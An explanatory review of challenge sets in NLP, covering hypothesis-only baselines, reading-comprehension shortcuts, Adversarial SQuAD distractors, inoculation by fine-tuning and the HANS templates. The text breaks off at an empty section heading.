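# Challenge sets in natural language processing: how they test for known shortcuts and why few are public and reusable

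## What challenge sets and shortcuts are

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer systems to work with human language, such as systems that translate, answer questions, or judge whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers compare these systems on test sets, in which each item has a gold label, the answer that counts as correct. Most are standard test sets, for which a team gathers a large pool of items by one procedure, trains models on most of the pool, and tests them on the rest. A challenge set instead isolates one difficult aspect of a task, often one where a known shortcut gives the wrong answer, and does not try to sample typical cases. A shortcut is a pattern in the data that lets a model score well without the ability the test is meant to measure.

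Standard testing misses shortcuts because the training and test sets are random splits of the same pool of data. If the collection procedure leaves an accidental pattern in the pool, the pattern ends up in both sets, and a model that learns it in training can use it to score well on the test. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro argue in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in language datasets, that test items from the same distribution as the training data are therefore unsuitable for exposing the problem.

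Published classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on a widely used collection of real and fake news articles. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, trained a classifier on only the subject field, without the article text, and got a perfect F1 of 1.000 (F1 combines how many of a system's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds). The real articles all came from one newswire and the fake ones from other outlets, and the two groups shared no subject labels. Removing the obvious giveaways barely helped, because traces of house style remained throughout the text. When Verma tested three models from this collection on LIAR, a separate set of fact-checked claims, they ranked true and false claims little better than chance. Some of that drop may come from the change of format, since LIAR contains short claims rather than full articles.

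### The hypothesis-only test

The best-known demonstration comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) has about 550,000 training pairs. Crowd workers were shown a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that was possibly true ("neutral") and one that was definitely false. For the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", the true hypothesis was "There are at least three people on a loading dock". The neutral one was that she was selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and the false one was that she was not taking money for them.

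Suppose a new model is trained and tested on the hypotheses alone, with the premise deleted from every item. The model can't tell whether "Nobody is in a pool" is true, because that depends entirely on the missing premise. If the hypotheses carried no clues to the labels, the model could only guess, and with three equally common labels it would be right about 33% of the time.

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, ran this test with ELECTRA-Small, a compact language model from 2020. The model got 89.4% right when given both sentences and still got 61.6% right without the premise.

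The extra 28 points come from the habits of people who write sentences quickly for pay. The easiest way to contradict a caption is to negate it, and the phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the SNLI training hypotheses, every time with the label "contradiction". *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes other habits. The writers replaced specific words with generic ones such as "animal" and "outdoors" in true hypotheses, and added a purpose or a cause to neutral ones, which also made them longer. Some of these habits probably come from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true hypothesis.

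The exact score depends on the classifier. Gururangan and colleagues got 67% on SNLI with a simple word-counting classifier, and about 53% on MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text. A hypothesis-only score is thus a lower bound on the accuracy possible from the clues alone. Román Jaimes proposes treating this score as the real baseline instead of 33%, which seems right because a model could score 60% on SNLI without using the premise.

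To test whether models that see both sentences still rely on the clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into the items their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and the rest ("hard"). The best of three NLI models from that period scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The hard score is far above chance, so the model did use the premise, but much of its overall score of 86.5% came from items it could have answered without reading the premise. Those models are now old, but the clues are in the dataset, so any new model trained on SNLI is exposed to them too.

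Replacing the crowd workers with a language model does not remove the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on items written by GPT-4. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contained stronger versions of the same patterns.

Some newer datasets pass this test. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which tests knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures, reports that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has an F1 score of about 87 on normal items when given both sentences, and between 21 and 28 across normal and hard items without the premise. But a model that mostly answers "neutral" when it has no premise would also score below 33 on an F1 averaged over the labels. And the test is most sensitive when the model has trained on the dataset's own hypotheses, because otherwise it has had little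 chance to learn their quirks.

### Four shortcuts in reading comprehension

Reading comprehension is the task of answering a question from a given text. Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, found that researchers had detected four kinds of shortcut there:

- Entity type: the question starts with "When", the passage contains one date, and the model returns the date.
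- Text overlap: the model takes its answer from whichever sentence shares the most words with the question.
- Statistical bias: in a multiple-choice test, the model picks the option that most resembles correct options from training, whatever the passage is about.
- Position bias: the answers in training sat in the first sentence, so the model answers from the first sentence.

A single item can be answered using more than one shortcut. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. The passage has only one date, November 2014, and a 2017 system called BiDAF found it even when the question was cut to the word "When". If the passage had contained other dates, word overlap with the full question would still have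 identified the right sentence.

Across the whole SQuAD test, BiDAF scored an F1 of 14.9 when given only the first word of each question, against 77.2 with full questions, so entity type alone is rarely enough to find the answer. Overlap with the question matters more. For 76% of questions, the answer was in the sentence most similar to the question, and BiDAF scored 80.6 on those and 66.4 on the others.

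The evidence for statistical bias comes from RACE, a set of English exam questions with four options each. *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2021) describes "magnet options", which are unrelated to the passage but which models often select.

*Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested position bias by deliberately training BERT, a standard model of the time, only on SQuAD items whose answer lies in the first sentence. This model scored 85.8 F1 on test questions with first-sentence answers and 12.1 on the rest. BERT trained on the full SQuAD training set scored 88.7 and 88.6 on the same two groups. The experiment shows that a model will take this shortcut if the training data offer it, but the full SQuAD training set mostly doesn't.

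All of these reading comprehension systems predate 2022, and their scores are weak evidence about the models of 2026, which people often use without fine-tuning (further training on examples of one task). A model that isn't fine-tuned on a dataset is less likely to learn the dataset's accidental patterns, unless its pretraining data included items from the dataset.

### Challenge sets and the two kinds of edit

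Once researchers have identified a shortcut, they can write items on which it fails. They often do this by editing items from an existing dataset, called the base dataset. Ho and colleagues classify these edits by how they affect the gold label.

A label-preserving edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. For example, someone could add a sentence to the Sony passage saying that hackers broke into a different company in 2011. The correct answer would still be November 2014, but a model that picks a date near the word "hackers" may now return 2011.

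A label-changing edit alters the correct answer. For example, Román Jaimes keeps the hypothesis "The boys are outside" and rewrites the premise so that the boys are jumping on a trampoline inside, which turns entailment into contradiction. A model that ignores the premise gives the same answer to both versions, so it gets at least one wrong and cannot exceed 50% accuracy on a set of such pairs.

Edits that preserve the label catch models that change their answer when they shouldn't, while edits that change the label catch models that fail to update it. Researchers have used the first kind far more. In the survey's table of editing methods for reading comprehension, eleven preserve the label and four change it, probably because somebody has to work out each new answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, advised dataset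 makers to do this by hand, because automating it usually requires a model that can already perform the task. By 2025 such models existed. Román Jaimes had GPT-5 mini write the edits and a panel of language models check them, and discarded every edit on which the panel disagreed.

Researchers make some challenge sets by editing existing examples, others by writing items from scratch, and others by filling sentence templates from word lists. In *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2018) observe that handmade sets typically have hundreds of items and cover more varied phenomena, while sets generated by programs have thousands of items, occasionally over a million, and cover a narrower range.

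The idea is older than neural networks. Around 1990, developers of machine translation used "test suites" of specially constructed sentences, a practice discussed in *Using Test Suites in Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (King and Falkedal, 1990). *TSNLP* (Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues, 1996) lists four properties that distinguish a test suite from a sample of ordinary text: systematicity, control over the data, exhaustivity, and the inclusion of negative data, meaning ungrammatical items that a system should reject, such as "He the boy saw". The TSNLP suite had roughly 5,000 items in each of three languages. Test suites then fell out of favor for about two decades, and Belinkov and Glass suggest that large-scale scoring of statistical systems replaced them. The challenge sets that revived the idea usually test a few phenomena and mostly do not aim to be exhaustive.

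### What failure and success prove

Gardner and colleagues say that a challenge set has only negative predictive power. A model that fails the set has a gap between what it does and what the task requires, but a model that passes may still lack the ability being tested, because the set covers a finite number of cases and another shortcut may work on all of them.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows that the same limit applies to the hypothesis-only test. It describes a dataset with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, where the pair determines the label. Of the nine combinations, for example, A with B meant entailment, A with F contradiction and A with D neutral. No single code word reveals the label, so a model that sees only one of the sentences learns nothing from the code, and the dataset passes the hypothesis-only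 test. But a model that sees both can score 100% without understanding either sentence, so the dataset is worthless as a test of inference.

SNLI contains a milder version of this. When Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had been getting wrong. In one of these items, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". No human could call that a contradiction from the one word, but the model had learned that children in SNLI's captions tend to smile at cameras.

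A failure counts against the model only if the gold label is right and the item makes sense. Ho and colleagues cite work on text classification and entailment in which editing items often changed their meaning or made them ungrammatical. Even a valid failure doesn't show why the model failed. Schlegel and colleagues distinguish a model whose training data lacked the phenomenon from a type of model that cannot learn it. More training examples may help in the first case.

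### Public, reusable, widely adopted

A challenge set is useful beyond its first paper only if other people can run it. A set is public if anyone can obtain its items or the program that generates them. It is reusable if another team can run it unchanged on a new model and compare the result with earlier scores. It is widely adopted if other teams do so.

A test can be public without being reusable. A program that searches for items that fool a particular model may be free to download, but it gives every team a different test. Older test suites had a more basic version of this problem. Balkan, Arnold and Meijer (1994), in *Test Suites for Natural Language Processing*, found "surprisingly few" suites publicly available, and few of those they examined had the systematic annotation, software tools and documentation that make reuse practical.

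Other teams don't automatically use a reusable set, either. Gururangan and colleagues released their hard SNLI items in 2018 and encouraged others to evaluate on them. A year later, Feng and colleagues made their own hard split because they wanted the items that their particular model failed. "Hard" SNLI now meant two different sets of items, and scores on the two cannot be compared. When Ho and colleagues reported a lack of public challenge sets for reading comprehension, part of their complaint was that few teams other than their makers used the existing sets.

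## Adversarial SQuAD: distractor sentences that catch word matching

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) created Adversarial SQuAD by adding one misleading sentence to passages from SQuAD. They left the questions and answers unchanged.

SQuAD has 107,785 questions, each answered by a span, or run of words, from an accompanying passage. Researchers score answers by exact match, which requires an answer identical to the gold label, and by F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. If the gold label is "Denver Broncos" and the model answers "Broncos", it gets 0 for exact match and an F1 of 67, because everything it returned is right but half of the answer is missing. In 2017 the best system had an F1 of 84.7 and humans had 91.2, so the task looked nearly solved.

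The idea for the test came from image recognition, where researchers fool a classifier by adding noise too faint for people to see. The closest equivalent for text is a paraphrase, but programs of the time couldn't paraphrase reliably, and changing even one word can change what a sentence means. Jia and Liang used such changes in meaning to generate sentences that look almost like an answer to the question but are about something else, and checked whether models could tell the difference. A model that fails this test treats sentences with different meanings as equivalent. Jia and Liang call this "overstability", the opposite of an image classifier's oversensitivity to changes that don't matter.

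### How AddSent builds a distractor

Jia and Liang's main procedure is called AddSent. One of their items asks "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" According to the passage, two of Tesla's uncles raised enough money in January 1880 for him to leave Gospić for Prague, so the answer is Prague. AddSent then works as follows:

1. Alter the question. A program swaps names and numbers for similar ones, using a map of the vocabulary in which related words lie close together, and swaps nouns and adjectives for their antonyms. Here "Tesla" becomes "Tadakatsu" and 1880 becomes 1881. In another item "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
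2. Invent a fake answer. The program sorts the real answer into one of 26 types and looks up the fake answer that Jia and Liang chose for that type. For Prague it is Chicago.
3. Turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 handwritten grammar rules.
4. Have people correct it. The rules often produce broken English, so five crowd workers each edit the sentence, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or that contradicts the real answer. The result here is "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."
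5. Append the sentence to the passage.

The gold label is still Prague, so this is a label-preserving edit. Jia and Liang put the distractor at the end of the paragraph because a new first sentence would look like its topic, and one in the middle could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

Up to five corrected sentences can remain after step 4. AddSent tries each of them on the model under test and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If the program finds nothing to change in step 1, or the crowd workers reject every version, the question stays in the test unmodified.

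### Which variants consult the model

AddOneSent uses the same corrected sentences but picks one at random, so it never consults the model and every model gets the same items.

AddAny drops the requirement that the added text be grammatical English. It starts with ten random common words and goes through them one position at a time, trying 20 other common words and every word of the question in each position. It keeps whichever word most lowers the model's expected F1, calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. The output is gibberish full of words from the question. AddCommon runs the same search but leaves out the question's words.

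Jia and Liang developed the variants on two models, BiDAF and Match-LSTM, each as a single model and as an ensemble (several copies with pooled predictions). The scores are averages over those four systems on 1,000 SQuAD questions.

| Variant | Added text | Use of the model under test | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | None | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | A random corrected sentence | None | 43.4 |
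| AddSent | The most damaging corrected sentence | Tries each sentence | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Repeated search | 46.1 |
| AddAny | Ten words, some from the question | Repeated search | 6.7 |

AddAny lowers scores the most but is the least useful for comparing models, because each new model needs its own search. The word strings it found for the BiDAF ensemble cut that system's F1 to 2.7, but the single Match-LSTM still scored 48.8 on them. AddSent also adapts to the model, but it only chooses from a fixed list of sentences, which another team can download and run its own model on.

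### What the drop shows

Jia and Liang then ran AddSent on twelve more published systems that they had not used during development. Across all sixteen, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The ReasoNet ensemble, which had the best score on ordinary SQuAD, fell from 81.1 to 39.4, and no system scored above 47. AddOneSent was easier, with an average F1 of about 47.

Crowd workers took the same test, and their F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under AddSent. That drop comes mostly from the scoring. AddSent records the worst result over several versions of a question, and when several groups of people answer a question, one of them will sometimes make a mistake. Under AddOneSent, which uses only one version, people scored 89.2. When people answered the original question correctly but got it wrong under AddSent, only 27% of their wrong answers came from the added sentence.

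When models had answered the original question exactly right but failed after the distractor was added, 97% of their new answers came from the distractor. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures and found only one in which the added sentence could count as a real answer (the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic"). So the items are valid, and the models were choosing the wrong sentence.

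The pattern of successes suggests that the models chose the distractor by matching words. The BiDAF ensemble was more likely to answer correctly when the question shared an exact run of four words with the original passage, which was true of 41.5% of its successes and 21.0% of its failures. In those cases, the text around the real answer could compete with the distractor. The ensemble also did better on short questions. AddSent changes at least one word of the question to make the distractor, which can remove most of the resemblance if the question is short but leaves many matching words if it is long.

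Word matching explains only part of these failures. Chicago is a city, so the distractor also contains an answer of the right type, and the test can't separate reliance on text overlap from reliance on entity type. AddCommon lowered the average F1 by 30 points using words that were not picked from the question, which suggests that these systems also failed easily on odd input.

### Why training on distractors helped little

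The obvious remedy is to include distractors in the training data. Jia and Liang generated one for each SQuAD training question, omitting the human corrections because of their cost, and trained a BiDAF model on the original and modified questions together. Its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, close to its 75.1 on ordinary SQuAD.

They then made two superficial changes to the test. They put the distractor at the start of the passage and took the fake answers from a new list, with "Charles Babbage" replacing "Jeff Dean" as the fake person. The retrained model's F1 dropped to 39.2, only 5 points better than a model trained without distractors. Apparently it had learned a new shortcut from the training data, which was to ignore the last sentence and avoid the usual fake answers.

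Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, removed both giveaways with a procedure called AddSentDiverse. It inserts the distractor at a random position and takes the fake answer from the real answers to other SQuAD questions, matched by type. They used three data mixtures to train a stronger version of BiDAF, which then ranked third among single models on the SQuAD leaderboard. In the two mixtures with distractors, modified items made up 20% of the training data. The table gives the F1 scores.

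| Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | Distractor at end | Distractor at start | Random position | At start, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Models recognized distractors more by their position than by their fake answers. A model trained with every distractor at the start scored 79.8 when the test distractor was also at the start and 60.2 when it was at the end. A model trained with distractors at the end showed the reverse pattern. Varying only the fake answers raised the score by about 3 points.

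Wang and Bansal added features that mark synonyms and antonyms, which brought the AddSent score to 78.9, and then examined the remaining errors. Nearly two thirds were on questions that the model also got wrong without a distractor, so most of the errors had little to do with distractors. In a third of the errors, the model took its answer from the distractor. A few of those distractors did answer the question, so even a perfect reader would score below 100.

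It is still unclear how much better the AddSentDiverse model is at reading comprehension. The distractors in all the test variants in the table come from the same kind of rules, which turn an altered question into a statement, so a model could learn to recognise them by their form, wherever they are in the passage.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned retraining into a way of finding out why a model fails a challenge set. They start with a model trained on the base dataset and fine-tune it on a small number of challenge items, like a vaccine that contains a little of the pathogen. Then they test it on the base dataset and on challenge items that it hasn't seen. They distinguish three outcomes:

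- The model now does well on both. The fault was probably in the base dataset, which lacked variety, and the model could handle the phenomenon once it had some examples.
- Neither score moves. The fault is in the model, which can't adapt even after exposure.
- The score on the base dataset falls, whatever happens on the challenge set. The two sets pull the model in different directions, perhaps because one of them has accidental patterns that the other lacks.

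Liu and colleagues found all three outcomes. One set of NLI items, made by Naik and colleagues in 2018, adds the words "and true is true" to the hypothesis. Fine-tuning a model called ESIM on only 100 of these items closed over 90% of the gap. On items with spelling mistakes, fine-tuning barely helped. On items about numbers, 100 examples closed the whole gap but made ESIM much worse at ordinary NLI. That is too few examples to teach arithmetic, and Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could answer over 80% of the items. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the label "neutral".

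Adversarial SQuAD also produced the third outcome. After fine-tuning on 400 AddOneSent items, BiDAF closed more than 60% of the gap, but its performance on ordinary SQuAD fell by 7%. QANet, a newer model, showed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues think the models had again learned that the distractor is always the last sentence. Ignoring the last sentence hurts performance on ordinary SQuAD, where it sometimes contains the answer.

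Some of the drop after inoculation may come from the training method. Liu and colleagues continued training on challenge items alone, which can make a model forget what it learned before. Jia and Liang, and Wang and Bansal, mixed their distractors with ordinary questions, and their models lost about one point on ordinary SQuAD. A drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the two datasets conflict.

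There is a more serious problem with the outcome in which the gap closes. In *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities*, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2024) studied a challenge set in which one inserted word changes the answer. For example, inserting "almost" into "She scored a goal from 25 metres away" means there was no goal. Of the items that models trained only on SQuAD got right without the inserted word, they got only 11% right with it. Including 1,000 challenge items in the training data raised this figure to around 90% without lowering the SQuAD score. Under Liu and colleagues' interpretation, the models had the ability and SQuAD lacked examples.

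Schlegel and colleagues then moved words like "almost" to positions where they didn't change whether the event happened. "She scored a goal from almost 25 metres away" still describes a goal, so a model that understands "almost" should count it. The inoculated models got 0.03% of these items right because they had learned to skip any sentence that contained such a word.

Schlegel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use challenge sets without inoculation, and that better scores should come from a better model or from training data from a different source. After inoculation, a model can close the gap on held-out items from the same set by learning either the phenomenon or only the set's own patterns, and those patterns are easier to learn when a program wrote the items. Their objection is weaker when inoculation fails, as with the spelling mistakes, because a model that can't learn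 even the set's patterns from hundreds of examples does have some limitation.

### Old failures cited as current

The sixteen systems that Jia and Liang tested predate BERT and the other pretrained models that replaced them from 2018 on. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, complains that many later papers cited the 2017 result without mentioning this. One of his examples is an award-winning 2020 paper by Linzen, which cites Jia and Liang to support the claim that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably on unfamiliar data.

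Newer systems were already doing much better by then. Bowman lists AddSent F1 scores of 39 for ReasoNet, 64 for BERT-Base and 69 for XLNet-Base, a 2019 model, so the error had halved in two years. Bowman adds that a field that understates what its systems can do loses credibility with the people who deploy them and is badly placed to prepare for more capable ones.

These figures also show that the problem had shrunk but not disappeared. BERT-Base scored 87 on ordinary SQuAD, so a single added sentence still lowered its score by 23 points. A 2020 paper could have cited this smaller drop to make a similar argument, but few people had run the test again. Bowman knew of no Adversarial SQuAD scores for the best models of 2021, four years after its release, even though researchers were still citing the paper that introduced it.

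Other research showed a similar lag. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers that analysed pretrained models at a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT.

### Scores since 2023

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters and found that AddSent and AddOneSent were among the older challenge sets that remained difficult. The best F1 was 84.1 on AddSent and 85.0 on AddOneSent, 9 to 10 points below the same models' scores on ordinary SQuAD.

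Distractors seem to hurt prompted models less than fine-tuned ones. *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 three worked examples and then tested it on SQuAD with AddSentDiverse distractors. Its F1 fell from 89.6 to 68.0, while that of DeBERTa, fine-tuned on SQuAD, fell from 93.7 to 46.4. This fits the idea that much of the weakness comes from SQuAD's training questions, whose answers are usually in a sentence worded like the question. But a later model, GPT-4, still lost 14 F1 points on a related test in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), which added four misleading paragraphs to questions that require combining several facts.

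The most recent AddSent scores come from *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026), which tested ELECTRA-Base, a 2020 model with 110 million parameters. Fine-tuned on SQuAD, the model scored 85.5 exact match on ordinary questions and 68.9 on AddSent. When AddSent items made up a fifth of the training data, the scores rose to 90.0 and 88.4, and a further training method aimed at confusable names raised them to 90.7 and 89.9.

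That near-parity is a case of inoculation, and Schlegel and colleagues' objection fully applies to it. Unlike Jia and Liang, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh did not move the distractors to another position. *Power in Numbers* (2024) had trained the smaller ELECTRA-Small with one distractor per passage and again found that the improvement did not generalise well. Test questions may also have leaked into the training data. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained on 1,779 AddSent items, almost exactly half of the 3,560 in the public file, where the same question appears several times with different distractors. Unless they kept all versions of a question in the same half, the model was trained on some of the test questions and their answers.

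### Where the set stands in December 2026

The set is still public. Jia and Liang released their code and data in 2017. The dataset site Hugging Face offers a copy, *Adversarial Examples for SQuAD*, under the permissive MIT licence. Its loading script, *squad adversarial*, fetches the files from the original host, CodaLab, so the copy depends on both sites.

Comparing scores is harder than getting the files, because the files contain more than one version of many questions. AddOneSent adds at most one sentence for each of 1,000 questions, but its file has 1,787 items because it includes the unmodified questions. Jia and Liang counted each question once and, for AddSent, took the worst answer over all its versions. Averaging over all 3,560 items in the AddSent file gives the same model a higher score. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh analysed their errors item by item over all 3,560. Gupta and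 colleagues may have averaged over all items, since their AddSent and AddOneSent scores are less than a point apart, while in Bowman's table the two scores differ by 8 points for both BERT and XLNet.

The name "AddSentDiverse" also refers to more than one test. Chen and colleagues used TextFlint, a toolkit that edits test items automatically, to apply it to 9,292 SQuAD questions. They reported an F1 of 32.5 for BERT, half of BERT's AddSent score in Bowman's table. The two scores come from different tests, so they don't show a trend.

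The distractors can be unlike anything in a real article. One that Jia and Liang's crowd workers let through was "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters". Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026) argue that such synthetic edits are a poor guide to how text changes in practice. Instead of adding distractors, they built two new challenge sets by replacing SQuAD passages with later versions from Wikipedia's edit history.

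None of these scores comes from a leading model of 2025 or 2026. Such a model would probably do far better than ELECTRA-Base, but a high score would be hard to interpret because the model's training data may include the test items, a problem called contamination. SQuAD's questions and answers have been online since 2016, and AddSent doesn't change the answers, so a model that had memorised them could score well on Adversarial SQuAD without using the passage.

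## HANS: sentence templates that catch reliance on word overlap

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether NLI models judge entailment by checking that the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. A program generated 30,000 short premise-hypothesis pairs by filling sentence templates with words from a list. Unlike Adversarial SQuAD, HANS needed no crowd workers to write or correct its items, and the pairs are the same for every model.

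### The three heuristics

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models use three shortcuts, which they call heuristics. In each case the model answers "entailment" because the hypothesis repeats part of the premise:

- Lexical overlap: every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, in any order.
- Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise.
- Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

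| Heuristic | Where it gives the right answer | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | The artist and the student called the judge. → The student called the judge. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

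The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic, so a model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic will fail on all three kinds of item. To keep the groups separate, McCoy and colleagues excluded hypotheses that were subsequences from the lexical overlap group and hypotheses that were constituents from the subsequence group.

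They expected models to learn these heuristics because MultiNLI contains little evidence against them. Of its 392,702 training pairs, 2,158 support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 contradict it, while 1,004 support the constituent heuristic and 58 contradict it. Even the 261 exceptions may do little to stop a model from learning the lexical overlap heuristic, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those 133 by adding one rule about missing negation and still ignore word order in all other pairs.

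### How the templates work

Each heuristic has ten templates, five for which it gives the right answer and five for which it fails. The program generated 1,000 items from each template, or 10,000 per heuristic. One subsequence template pairs the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". It produces premises such as "The lawyer by the actor ran", which doesn't imply that the actor ran.

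The word list prevents some other shortcuts. Every noun in the core vocabulary is a plausible subject for every verb, so the program never produces a hypothesis like "The book read the student", which a model could reject as absurd without using the premise. Some templates need verbs that fit two constructions, such as "believed", which can take a person ("believed the doctor") or a whole clause ("believed the doctor left"). McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in each needed construction in the MultiNLI training set, so a model can't fail merely because its training data lacked that construction.

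Half of the items in HANS are labeled "entailment" and half "non-entailment". A model that follows the heuristics completely always answers "entailment", so it scores 100% on the first half and 0% on the second. The balance also exposes the opposite fault, where a model learns to treat word overlap as evidence against entailment and always answers "non-entailment". Both models score 50% overall, and random guessing scores about the same, so HANS results are informative only when split by label.

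NLI models normally choose among three labels, but HANS has only two, "entailment" and "non-entailment". McCoy and colleagues merged "contradiction" and "neutral" because the difference was often unclear for their items. For example, if the actor was helped by the judge, the actor may also have helped the judge, which suggests "neutral", but most people would assume the actor didn't, which suggests "contradiction". The researchers took the model's highest-scoring label of the three and counted "contradiction" or "neutral" as "non-entailment". The results changed little if they added those two scores first or merged the labels before training.

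Because HANS merges neutral and contradiction into one non-entailment label, a model that picks one of the three original labels at random will be right on about 33% of the entailed items and 67% of the others. A weak model can therefore seem to resist the heuristics when it is only guessing.

### What the first models did

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, and SPINN works from a parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammatical structure. BERT was the strongest NLI model of the four. The table gives accuracy in percent.

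| Model | MultiNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models answered "entailment" almost every time. BERT's few correct answers on non-entailed items came from particular templates. It got 39% right on items such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists", which doesn't mean that the presidents saw the tourists. It got 0% right on simple swaps of subject and object, such as the example with the doctors and the lawyer in the first table.

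People find HANS items harder than ordinary NLI items. Crowd workers scored 76%, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of 200 participants for missing easy control questions. Three linguists who didn't know the project scored 97%. The crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailed items (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so their mistakes don't look like reliance on the heuristics. Some templates are hard to read on purpose, such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", where the reader first takes "the doctors" as the people presented.

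BERT's failure on swaps probably comes more from the training data than from the model's design. Other researchers had found that BERT was good at tasks that require telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues think BERT had this information, but that training on MultiNLI did too little to make it use the information for inference.

### Adding similar items to the training data

To test this, they generated another 30,000 items from the same templates, none of them in HANS, and added them to the MultiNLI training set. BERT then scored 100% in all six groups, and ESIM scored at least 99%. BERT's MultiNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. DA still scored only 26% on the non-entailed overlap items, as expected of a model that doesn't use word order.

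Like inoculation by fine-tuning, this experiment can't tell whether a model has learned about syntax or about the templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore retrained the models with some templates left out and tested them on those. BERT's results were very uneven:

- On subject-object swaps, it went from 0% to 100% without having seen any in training.
- On passives that do entail the hypothesis, it fell from 100% to 0%. The training data still included passives with the opposite label, and BERT apparently learned to reject all of them.
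- On clauses after words like "unless" and "because", it had scored 50% when the clause wasn't entailed and 100% when it was. Afterwards it scored 100% and 3%. It now rejected "The banker ran" even when the premise said "Because the banker ran".

In the last two cases BERT replaced one shortcut with its opposite. The balanced labels reveal this, because BERT would have scored perfectly on the clauses if the test had contained only non-entailed items.

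The extra training also helped somewhat outside HANS. On a separate set of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed items rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences and from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### A hundred copies of one model

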